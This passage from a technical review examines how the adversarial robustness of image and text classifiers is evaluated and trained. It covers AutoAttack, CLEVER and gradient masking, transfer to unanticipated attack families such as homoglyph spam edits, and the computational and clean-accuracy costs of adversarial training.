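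The leaderboard also measures whether robustness drops suddenly just outside the training attacks. For example, a defender who trains in an L2 ball of radius 0.50 might face attacks of radius 0.51, and accuracy should barely change. The stability constant compares each attack the defender knew about with test attacks of nearly the same difficulty. It is the largest change in accuracy per unit of difficulty, so a lower value is better.

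Dai and colleagues compare only models that are deterministic, have non-zero gradients and run no optimisation while classifying, because their attacks could give misleading results on other models. This restriction makes the comparison cleaner, but it excludes defences that randomise or optimise their inputs, which most need to be tested with adaptive attacks.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because researchers often tested their own defences with badly tuned versions of PGD. AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning.

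Two of them are versions of APGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. The other uses a loss based on this ratio:

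DLR = −(score of the true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If a network gives the true class a score of 10 and the other two classes 8 and 5, DLR is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the network look far more confident but leaves DLR at −0.4, so this kind of overconfidence can't make the gradient vanish.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses the model's output scores instead of gradients. AutoAttack counts an input as lost if any of the four attacks succeeds, so it reports a union accuracy over algorithms.

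Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD left 89.5% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0.0% with the difference of logits ratio loss. On another, the four attacks left 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% accuracy separately, and 18.5% together. The 20.4% came from Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free attack beating gradient-based ones as a symptom of gradient masking.

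AutoAttack does not test changes outside the ball it searches. It varies the attack algorithm but keeps the shape and size of the perturbation set fixed. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel, for example, changes values along a sharp black-and-white edge by their full range, which is far beyond a budget of 8/255, so none of its four attacks covers this change. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test.

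AutoAttack can still reveal problems with benchmarks that use other kinds of distortion. Kaufmann and colleagues found that DINOv2 ViT-large kept 15.3% accuracy under ordinary PGD at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, but 0.0% under AutoAttack's two APGD attacks. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. DINOv2 has the highest UA2 score on their benchmark, but UA2 also relies on ordinary PGD, so a stronger search over the same eight distortions might well lower that score.

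Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack results usually come from a single budget. When they varied the budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the L-infinity ranking.

One method tests a defence with a group of attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each input. It selects the attacks and divides a fixed number of passes through the model among them. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change found for input x, the robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of inputs with d(x) > ε, so the same results give a curve over all budgets. In L2, a group limited to 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

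To rank defences, Scionis and colleagues measure how far each model's robustness falls below the best in the pool at each budget, over the whole range of budgets. This avoids choosing one budget arbitrarily. But when two models' robustness curves cross, a single index can't show which is safer at the budget a user cares about, so the curves are still worth reporting. The method also covers only pixel-distance norms (L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity), so it improves testing across attack strengths but doesn't add unanticipated kinds of perturbation.

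### Scores that run no attack

An attack can only show that a model fails at a certain distance from the original input. If the attack finds nothing, a better one might still succeed. Some researchers therefore estimate robustness from the network itself and call the result "attack-agnostic". *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes CLEVER as the first such score for large networks.

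CLEVER estimates a distance within which no adversarial example exists. It starts from the margin, the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of a rival class. It then estimates how fast the margin can fall, by sampling random points near the input, measuring the gradient at each, and using extreme value theory to infer the largest gradient in the region. The score is

safe distance = min( margin / largest gradient norm, R )

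where R is the radius of the sampled region.

For the linear classifier in the first section, with weights (2, −1) and a margin of 0.4, the gradient is the same everywhere. In L-infinity, the relevant gradient norm is the sum of the absolute weights, 3, so the safe distance is 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133. This agrees with the earlier result that the point is safe at a budget of 0.1 but not at 0.15. In L2, the relevant norm is √5, so the safe distance is about 0.179. CLEVER runs no attack, so its score doesn't depend on an attack algorithm, but it does depend on the choice of norm and gives no safe amount of warping or snow.

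Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the CLEVER score also shares a weakness with gradient attacks. If a designer puts a rounding step in front of an undefended network, the output changes in tiny jumps and is flat between them, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero and the network gets an extremely high robustness score. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, but Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which the theory allows. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples almost never land on one, so nearly every sampled gradient is still zero.

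Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know what their network does to its input. A designer can apply the rounding step in the forward pass and ignore it when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. Weng and colleagues tried this on an ImageNet network with each of two masking steps. With randomly chosen rival classes, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with coarser colour values and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer inflated the score.

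The reply by Weng and colleagues deals with gradient masking that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that someone aware of the problem might work around it, and was also concerned about numerical errors that nobody notices. The reply addresses part of this by using the network's raw scores, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients. But CLEVER still estimates the largest gradient from a sample, so its safe distance is also an estimate, not a guarantee.

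## What anticipating an attack gains, and what happens outside it

When Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced ImageNet-UA in 2019, they made a case against defences built around known attacks. It comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Future attackers will use inputs outside the perturbation set that the defender assumed.
2. Robustness inside that set does not carry over to inputs outside it.
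3. The defence will therefore fail when someone needs it.

Both premises can be partly true, so the conclusion depends on how often attackers use attacks outside the anticipated set and how much robustness, if any, carries over to those attacks. Researchers can measure how much carries over by training a network on one attack family and testing it on others. There is much less evidence on how often attackers leave the set.

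### Whether attackers leave the set

Kang, Sun and colleagues support the first premise with the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of adverts. An advertiser can see whether an advert got through and try something else if it didn't. If a defence works well against the attacks it assumes, an attacker like this has a reason to try other kinds.

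Attackers can also use an attack that a defence did not anticipate with little effort. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) altered spam text messages and sent them between real phones. One of their attacks replaces ordinary letters with homoglyphs, which are characters from another script that look the same, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". These messages arrived intact on both Android and iPhone. Mezo, the most accurate of the three filtering apps they tested, caught 89.6% of a sample of spam messages in their original form and 41.2% of the same messages with homoglyphs.

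This shows that spammers could benefit from the attack, but not that they use it. Most of the evidence for the first premise has the same limitation, because researchers invented nearly all the attacks in this literature, including those in ImageNet-UA. The premise seems safe to assume for attackers who can observe the result and try again, but is closer to a reasonable guess for others.

### The gain inside the set

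Training on an attack helps a great deal against that attack. The first edition of ImageNet-UA reports UAR, which compares a model's accuracy under an attack with that of a model trained on the attack. On ImageNet-100, L-infinity training with a budget of 16 levels out of 255 raises an ordinary ResNet-50's UAR against L-infinity attacks from 7.3 to 89.1.

For each of the eight attacks in that study, at least one of the 48 trained networks scored above 80, and often above 90. The best network trained on L-infinity or L2 alone averaged 50.7 over the six held-out attacks. A defender who guesses the attack correctly can therefore do much better than one who relies on robustness to one attack carrying over to others.

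A model can still make many errors when its training anticipated the right type of attack. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 in the 2023 edition keeps 38.9% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, half the budget it trained on. At the full 8/255, Kaufmann and colleagues found that PGD reduces accuracy to 23.9%. A stronger pair of attacks reduces it to 18.4%, so the model misclassifies about four in five images even when the attacker stays within the assumed set.

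### How much robustness carries over

In the first edition of ImageNet-UA, L-infinity training gave some protection against the six held-out attacks, so the second premise is not strictly true. In the table, each budget is the largest change allowed to any colour value, out of 255, and the last column is the average UAR over the held-out attacks.

| L-infinity training budget | Clean accuracy | UAR on L-infinity | Mean UAR on six held-out attacks |
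|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a budget of a single level more than doubles the mean UAR on attacks the network never trained on, and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. The mean UAR has tripled by a budget of 4 and starts to fall beyond 8. Between budgets of 4 and 32, UAR on the L-infinity attack rises from 72.1 to 88.1, while the mean on the held-out attacks drops from 42.3 to 31.8. An evaluator who ran only L-infinity attacks would conclude that the network trained at 32 was more robust than the one trained at 4.

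Kang, Sun and colleagues interpret the fall as overfitting to L-infinity distortions. Clean accuracy also falls with the larger budget, but low clean accuracy alone doesn't explain a mean UAR as low as 31.8, since an L2-trained network with only 68.3% clean accuracy still had a mean UAR of 50.5.

How much robustness carries over to other attacks also depends on the training attack. The next table shows the scores against L-infinity attacks of four networks, one from each of four training families, all with UARs of about 90 against the attack they were trained on.

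| Training attack | UAR on the training attack | UAR on L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| L2 | 88.5 | 79.6 |
| L1 | 87 | 59 |
| Elastic | 91 | 31 |

The L2-trained network resists L-infinity attacks nearly as well as one trained on them. The Elastic-trained network, which learned to handle warped images, scores 31 against L-infinity attacks, about a third of the L-infinity network's score but four times the undefended network's 7.3.

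An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that heavier training against one family of attacks can reduce robustness to others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used 32 attacks from five families, with six or seven strengths per family. They trained networks against these attacks and tested each network on all 32. When they raised the Elastic training budget to 4 and beyond, accuracy generally improved against strong Elastic attacks and fell against all the other families.

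"Fell" here means relative to lighter Elastic training. In the first edition of ImageNet-UA, increasing the Elastic budget from 2 to 8 raised UAR on Elastic from 68 to 91 but lowered UAR on L-infinity from 37 to 31. The extra training lost some of the robustness that had carried over to L-infinity, but most of it remained.

Doubling an Elastic budget may not increase difficulty as much as doubling an L-infinity budget, so Kang and colleagues drew only conclusions that would hold if the budgets were spaced differently. In an appendix, they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, which made the L1 and Elastic attacks look stronger than the full results showed. An experiment that trains on one attack family and tests on others could easily mislead in the same way if it uses a single strength per family.

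### Whether L2 is a better guess than L-infinity

If a defender can train on only one family, L2 looks like the better choice in these early experiments. In the experiment with 32 attacks, Kang and colleagues found that L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks, but higher accuracy against everything else. In the first edition of ImageNet-UA, the best mean UAR was 50.7 for L2 training and 42.3 for L-infinity training.

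The 2023 edition seems to agree. On UA2, its average over the eight core attacks, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 1.6, one trained on L-infinity at 8/255 scores 10.0, and one trained on L2 with a budget of 5 scores 13.9. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the baseline for this reason. But the scores for the separate attacks are less clear:

| Attack | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training |
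|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Average (UA2) | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Average without JPEG | 1.8% | 10.4% | 10.2% |

L2 training's overall lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where it is ahead by 32.8 points. On the other seven attacks, the two networks are about level, with L-infinity training very slightly ahead on average.

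Even the JPEG result may not be typical of L-infinity training. Two newer networks, trained on L-infinity at 4/255, kept 39.0% and 52.6% accuracy against the same JPEG attack. They differ from the ResNet-50 in both architecture and training budget, so it's hard to say which matters.

The results on CIFAR-10 are also mixed. In one comparison, L2 training had a UA2 of 45.8 and L-infinity training 41.5. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained networks on a generated version of CIFAR-10 a thousand times larger, the scores were 51.2 and 51.5. In a third comparison, L2 training scored much lower, at 21.4 against 39.8. But that L2 network had 95.5% clean accuracy, almost the same as an undefended one, which suggests that its training was very light. L2 is probably still a reasonable first choice, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline scores suggest.

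The two editions also report very different scores for how well robustness carries over. At an L-infinity training budget of 8, the mean UAR is 42.2 and UA2 is 10.0. Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring, because UAR is relative to what training on each attack achieves, while UA2 is plain accuracy. UA2 also covers the full 1,000 classes instead of 100. Both scores rise several-fold after training on L-infinity or L2, but the ResNet-50 still gets nine in ten attacked images wrong, which makes it a weak defence.

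### Better networks with the same assumption

Some of the ResNet-50's weakness may come from its old architecture rather than the choice of training attack. When trained at the same L-infinity budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 7.9, compared with 22.3 for the newer ConvNeXt-base and 25.8 for ViT-base. Adversarial training accounts for only part of the higher scores, because some modern networks score between 15 and 20 without it. A defender can improve UA2 more by changing the network than by switching from L-infinity to L2 training.

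*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines such design choices on a larger scale by fine-tuning 40 pretrained networks on six small image datasets, using L-infinity attacks at 4/255. It then tests them on 23 types of perturbation. Twelve are adversarial, with AutoAttack's four algorithms each run in the L-infinity, L2 and L1 balls. The other eleven are random corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. Four of the 23, the L-infinity attacks, belong to the family used in training.

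Networks that did well on one kind of perturbation tended to do well on the others. The study groups the results into clean accuracy, the three adversarial norms and the random corruptions, then measures how similar the network rankings are between each pair of groups. The average correlation was 0.795, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.850 among large networks and 0.611 among small ones.

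However, a high correlation is compatible with poor robustness. If every network lost exactly 40 points of accuracy when the attack changed from L-infinity to L2, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. The accuracies themselves are more informative. On two of the six datasets, the best network stayed above 80% in all five groups. The best configuration overall, a ConvNeXt-base, averaged 66% accuracy (a sum of 19.79 out of a possible 30).

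These figures are much better than any in ImageNet-UA, but the test was also easier. The datasets have far fewer classes than ImageNet, and one of the five groups is clean accuracy. More importantly, the corruptions outside the pixel-distance norms were random, with no attacker searching for the worst blur or snowfall. Kaufmann and colleagues found that random versions of the ImageNet-UA distortions left an undefended ResNet-50 with 55.2% accuracy, while optimised versions left it with 1.6%. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* shows that robustness can carry over well between pixel-distance norms and to ordinary image damage, but it is weak evidence about robustness to an attacker who optimises a new kind of distortion.

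### Character edits and homoglyphs in text messages

In text, the families are easier to tell apart. Salman and colleagues used nine attacks on BERT, a language model they trained to recognise spam. Five make small visible edits to words, such as inserting or deleting a letter or splitting a word with a space, and a sixth replaces a whole word with a similar one. The other three work on the character encoding. One inserts invisible characters, one substitutes homoglyphs (characters that look alike), and one uses control characters to change the order of the displayed text.

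They trained one version of BERT on examples of all nine attacks, and another on examples of only two (inserted letters and invisible characters). They generated the examples once and added them to the training data, which is simpler than adversarial training with PGD. The table gives the share of altered spam each version caught for the seven attacks the second version wasn't trained on.

| Attack | No attacks in training | Two attacks | All nine attacks | Gap between two and nine |
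|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.3 |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.2 |
| Look-alike symbols ("0" for "o") | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | −0.3 |
| Similar words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% | −0.3 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| Reordered text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 4.0 |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 19.8 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over within a family of attacks but much less well between families. The gaps are at most 2.3 points for the first five attacks, which they put in the same family as inserted letters, compared with 19.8 points for homoglyphs.

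The small gaps are weaker evidence than they appear, because BERT already caught 94% to 97% of these messages before it had trained on any attack, which left hardly any room for a gap. The test also used only 300 messages, so a difference of 0.3 points is about one message.

Training on two attacks raised the catch rate for homoglyphs by 38.4 points, which is 66% of the 58.2-point gain from training on all nine. For added spaces, the gain was 2.3 points, or 50% of the 4.6 points from training on all nine. By this measure, robustness carried over better to homoglyphs than to added spaces, even though added spaces belong to the training family. The share was above 90% for deleted and swapped letters, so the division into families still has some value, but it is a less reliable guide to where robustness carries over than the raw gaps imply.

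The version trained on two attacks still missed one homoglyph message in five, while the version trained on homoglyphs missed one in 200. To a spammer who sends thousands of messages, the share that still gets through matters more than how much training reduced it. Salman and colleagues reused altered messages they had generated earlier, so a spammer who searched for new alterations against the trained version would probably get more through.

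### What the bet is worth

These experiments contradict the second premise as stated, because robustness to one attack partly transfers to others. The conclusion might still hold if too little transfers. One way to find out is to calculate how often a defender must guess the future attack correctly for training against that guess to be worthwhile.

Take the two ResNet-50s from the 2023 edition of ImageNet-UA. Against L-infinity attacks at 4/255, the L-infinity network keeps 38.9% accuracy and the L2 network 34.1%. Over the eight other attacks, they average 10.0% and 13.9%. Suppose a fraction p of attacks are L-infinity attacks and the rest are spread evenly over the other eight. The expected accuracies are

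L-infinity training: 38.9p + 10.0(1 − p)

L2 training: 34.1p + 13.9(1 − p)

L-infinity training is better only if more than about 45% of attacks are the kind the defender expected. If p is the share of expected attacks, this is the condition that 4.8p is greater than 3.9(1 − p).

That threshold depends heavily on JPEG attacks. If they are excluded, L-infinity training also has the higher average on the remaining attacks, so it is the better choice at any value of p. L-infinity training gains 4.8 points on each L-infinity attack and loses 32.8 on each JPEG attack, so one JPEG attack cancels the gain from almost seven L-infinity attacks. A defender who knew how common JPEG attacks were would know most of what they need to choose between these two networks.

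The 38.9% and 34.1% also come from ordinary PGD. The stronger attacks reduce the L-infinity network to 33.8%, but Kaufmann and colleagues give no matching figure for the L2 network. The threshold would stay at 45% if both networks lost the same amount, and would rise if the L2 network lost less.

The same method shows when L-infinity training is better than no defence. The ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of unaltered images correctly, and the L-infinity network 54.5%. If every attack is an L-infinity attack at 4/255, the L-infinity network is more accurate overall once attackers alter more than about 36% of all inputs. If every attack comes from the eight other families, the threshold is 72%. These thresholds treat all errors as equally bad. A defender who considers a successful attack far worse than an ordinary mistake would prefer the L-infinity network at a much lower share of altered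 inputs.

Unfamiliar inputs can also occur without an attacker. On the random versions of the ImageNet-UA distortions, the ordinary network had 55.2% accuracy, the L2 network 43.2% and the L-infinity network 40.6%. The L2 and L-infinity networks lost fewer points from their clean accuracy, but that accuracy was so much lower to begin with that they still did worse. If a defender is mainly worried about bad weather or poor cameras, this kind of training is likely to reduce accuracy.

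So far, p has been a fixed number, which assumes that attackers choose their methods without regard to the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can choose the attack family it handles worst. For both ResNet-50s, that family is Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons on the image. It leaves the L-infinity network with 0.7% accuracy and the L2 network with 0.3%. The ViT-base trained on L-infinity does better, but still reaches only 8.1%. People labelled 93.0% of Kaleidoscope images correctly, so most of the images remain recognisable.

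The argument's second premise is too strong, but its conclusion is about right for an attacker who can choose freely among attack families. An average accuracy of 10% on unanticipated attacks doesn't help much if the attacker can always pick the one that reduces accuracy to below 1%. Against attackers who don't know the defence or can't choose the attack, the robustness that carries over to unanticipated attacks has some value, and the calculation with p is the right one.

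### When attackers are constrained

Assuming future attack types in advance is sound if something outside the defender's model limits attackers to those types. This may be true of some spam text messages. Salman and colleagues assume that a spammer won't alter web links, email addresses or phone numbers, which is plausible because the spammer usually needs the recipient to use them, and a change would often break them. A defence can rely on this kind of constraint because breaking it would defeat the purpose of the attack. Malware authors face a similar constraint, since the altered program must still do its job.

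Constraints that come from the delivery channel need more care. Salman and colleagues found that the reordering attack did not survive being sent from a phone, and they left it out of their list of realistic threats. But the messaging app corrupted the control character during composition, before the message reached the network, and they sent every test message from one model of phone. A spammer who submits messages in bulk through a gateway doesn't use that app, and may be able to deliver the attack. A filter on the receiving side that removes such characters before the classifier reads the message would be a firmer constraint, because the sender can't avoid it.

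The attacker's constraint also has to match the one assumed in training. Kang and colleagues mention attacks that use fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects. Someone who has to fool a camera with a sticker can't adjust every pixel, as the usual L-infinity attacker can, but the sticker can change the pixels it covers by far more than 8/255. Training on the L-infinity ball would prepare the network for many changes this attacker can't make, but not for the large changes a sticker makes to a small area.

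## What adversarial training costs in computation and ordinary accuracy

Even if the expected attack never comes, training a model against it takes several times more computation than standard training, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

### Counting the passes

Ordinary training handles each batch with one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes its gradient. Each step of PGD needs its own pair, so K steps add K pairs of passes to the one that updates the weights:

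cost per update = (K + 1) × ordinary training

With ten attack steps, an update takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. A defender who trains on the worst of three attack families, at ten steps each, needs 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 pairs of forward and backward passes per update, plus three forward passes to find which altered input has the highest loss.

This count is a little high, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A full backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, but an attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights, which halves its backward pass. An ordinary update therefore takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, and an attack step takes 2. Ten-step training takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, or 7.7 times the ordinary amount, and training against the worst of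 three attack families takes 66, or 22 times. Bartoldson and colleagues' own procedure takes 27, or 9 times, because its loss also compares the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image.

The saving depends on the code, because a program that computes the weight gradients at every attack step and then discards them still needs the full 11 times the computation.

### What the count leaves out

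The count covers only one update, and adversarial training often needs more updates on larger networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust model trained on 500 million samples, nearly all of them synthetic. Tuning adds more computation because each attack family has its own budget, step size and number of steps. A defender who tries five settings for each of three families completes 15 training runs before the final one.

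Adversarial training takes a manageable amount of time at small scale. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD for 100 epochs in just under two hours on CIFAR-10 and about eight hours on Tiny-ImageNet. Text models can take longer. One model in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) took about 40 hours on four H100 GPUs to train on four kinds of attack together.

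### Reusing gradients and taking fewer steps

"Free" adversarial training avoids most of the extra passes. A single backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the input, so the method uses each pass to update both. It repeats this m times on the same batch, strengthening the perturbation each time. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. However, the network trains on fewer distinct batches, and each perturbation builds on gradients from weights that have since changed.

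One-step training keeps the usual schedule but replaces PGD with FGSM, usually from a random starting point. This costs two pairs of passes per update. Pan and Yao compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and no extra data:

| Training method | Time | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6,954 s | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 82.4% | 50.5% |
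| Free | 1,979 s | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| One step, no random start | 1,996 s | 69.2% | 37.3% |
| One step, random start | 1,902 s | 77.7% | 43.1% |
| LIET, a newer one-step method | 2,605 s | 80.7% | 50.0% |

Free training appears to match plain PGD in under a third of the time, but it is 6 points less robust and 7 points less accurate on clean images than PGD with weight averaging, which smooths the weights over the course of training. Of the two versions of PGD in the table, the averaged one is the fairer comparison, because Pan and Yao say they gave every method weight averaging.

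LIET takes 37% as long as averaged PGD and comes within half a point of it in robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET scores 19.9% to averaged PGD's 19.8%. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful, but other one-step methods came almost as close to averaged PGD on CIFAR-10.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) reports that accuracy against PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy against the one-step attack rises quickly. Anyone who measured only accuracy against the training attack would think the model was improving.

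A made-up example with one input value shows how this can happen. Suppose the budget is 8, and the loss is 0.2 at the original value, rises to 5 at a change of 4, and falls to 0.1 at a change of 8. The gradient at the original value points towards the peak, but the one-step attack jumps the full 8 and lands where the loss is 0.1, so the input looks safe during training. PGD moves in steps of 2 and finds the peak at 4.

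The attack in this example lowered the loss it was supposed to raise. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such inputs abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse. Penalising them during training prevented the collapse with negligible extra computation. Random starts also help, probably because the attack no longer lands in one predictable place.

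Neither remedy is fully reliable across datasets and runs. In Pan and Yao's tests, one-step training with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points in AutoAttack accuracy over three runs on CIFAR-10. ELLE, a method designed to prevent the collapse, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which is consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. NuAT matched LIET on CIFAR-10 but fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where averaged PGD reached 26.9%. A defender who uses a one-step method should therefore check it against a multi-step attack throughout training, which uses up a little of the computation saved.

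### Generating attacks once, or for fewer models

Generating the attacks once before training and reusing them also reduces computation. Running ten-step PGD in each of 100 epochs takes 1,000 attack steps per training image, while running it once beforehand takes ten.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes REIN-EAD, a system that moves a camera around a scene to counter adversarial patches, which are patterns an attacker places in view. Yang and colleagues train it on a collection of patches made in advance with several attack strategies, which they say takes less computation than generating patches during training. They call the approach adversary-agnostic, but the patches come from attacks they already knew. Fixed patches also miss any weaknesses the network develops during training. Yang and colleagues report good results against unseen and adaptive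 attacks, though the moving camera may explain much of this.

A defender can also shorten training by attacking fewer images. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) periodically picks a representative subset of the training data and trains only on that. This cut training time by a factor of two to three, with a slight loss of clean and robust accuracy.

Several models can share the computation spent on adversarial training. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, put one adversarially trained network in front of several existing classifiers and left the classifiers unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this beat adversarial training of the classifiers themselves by an average of 6.2 points under attack and 8.2 points on clean images. The protection did not transfer to CIFAR-10 classifiers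 left out of the training, so a defender who adds a new model has to repeat the training.

### Why training without labels costs more

Contrastive training uses unlabelled images to teach a network to give similar representations to two "views" of the same image, such as different crops, and dissimilar representations to views of different images. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the adversarial version, in which PGD alters both views to raise the contrastive loss before each update.

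Every attack step therefore processes two images instead of one. Contrastive training also needs more epochs to converge, and the two factors multiply. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) gives times on four GPUs:

| Method | Time per epoch | Epochs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 69.6 s | 200 | 3.9 hours |
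| ACL, the basic contrastive version | 126.8 s | 1,000 | 35 hours |
| AdvCL, with extra views and an extra loss | 377.9 s | 1,000 | 105 hours |

Sharing the representation across several tasks offsets some of this computation. Training a simple classifier on top of it took about 140 seconds, whereas adversarially retraining the whole network for a task took 57 minutes.

Free training also shortens adversarial training in self-supervised learning. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ghofrani and Jamshidi, 2025) reports that training SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, for 500 epochs with five-step PGD took 934 minutes. The free version, with 167 epochs and three repeats per batch, took 157 minutes. A simple count of passes gives an expected speedup of (500 × 6) / (167 × 3), or 6.0, and the measured speedup was 5.9.

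The version that required less computation was also more robust on CIFAR-10, with 24.5% accuracy against PGD at 8/255 compared with 16.8%, although clean accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.3%. A different method, which used 16 crops per image and only ten epochs, improved both results, reaching 33.3% robust and 75.9% clean accuracy in 97 minutes. Much of the computation usually spent on contrastive training may therefore be due to an inefficient training procedure.

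### How far more computation goes

Bartoldson and colleagues measured what extra computation buys on CIFAR-10 in L-infinity at 8/255. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss with

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The second and third terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and it is higher when the generated images are of poorer quality.

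Following this law raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to 73.7%. With the same training computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third the size also beat its accuracy by nearly a percentage point. Earlier defences had used networks too large for the amount of data.

But the law predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs, while Bartoldson and colleagues' best model used a little over 10²¹. Part of the remaining error comes from the attacked images themselves. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong, and the team concluded that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object.

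Results for text classifiers are more encouraging, because the computation needed for defence grew more slowly than the computation used for pretraining. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the computation needed to push an attack's success rate below 10% on Pythia language models trained to detect spam. This grew as pretraining computation raised to a power between 0.55 and 0.66, depending on which model size was left out of the fit. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times the pretraining computation needs about four times as much for the defence. However, models trained on a weaker attack, which tries random tokens, did not reach the target at any size.

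Scaling results that don't use worst-case attacks need careful interpretation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that attack success falls by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size, but this is an average over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions. The largest models in that study are versions of DINOv2, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that a DINOv2 model had zero accuracy under two strong L-infinity attacks.

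### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Kaufmann and colleagues' ResNet-50 by about 22 points. The loss can be much smaller with weaker attacks and stronger networks. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) reports losses of 1.4 to 3.2 points for four ResNets on ImageNet.

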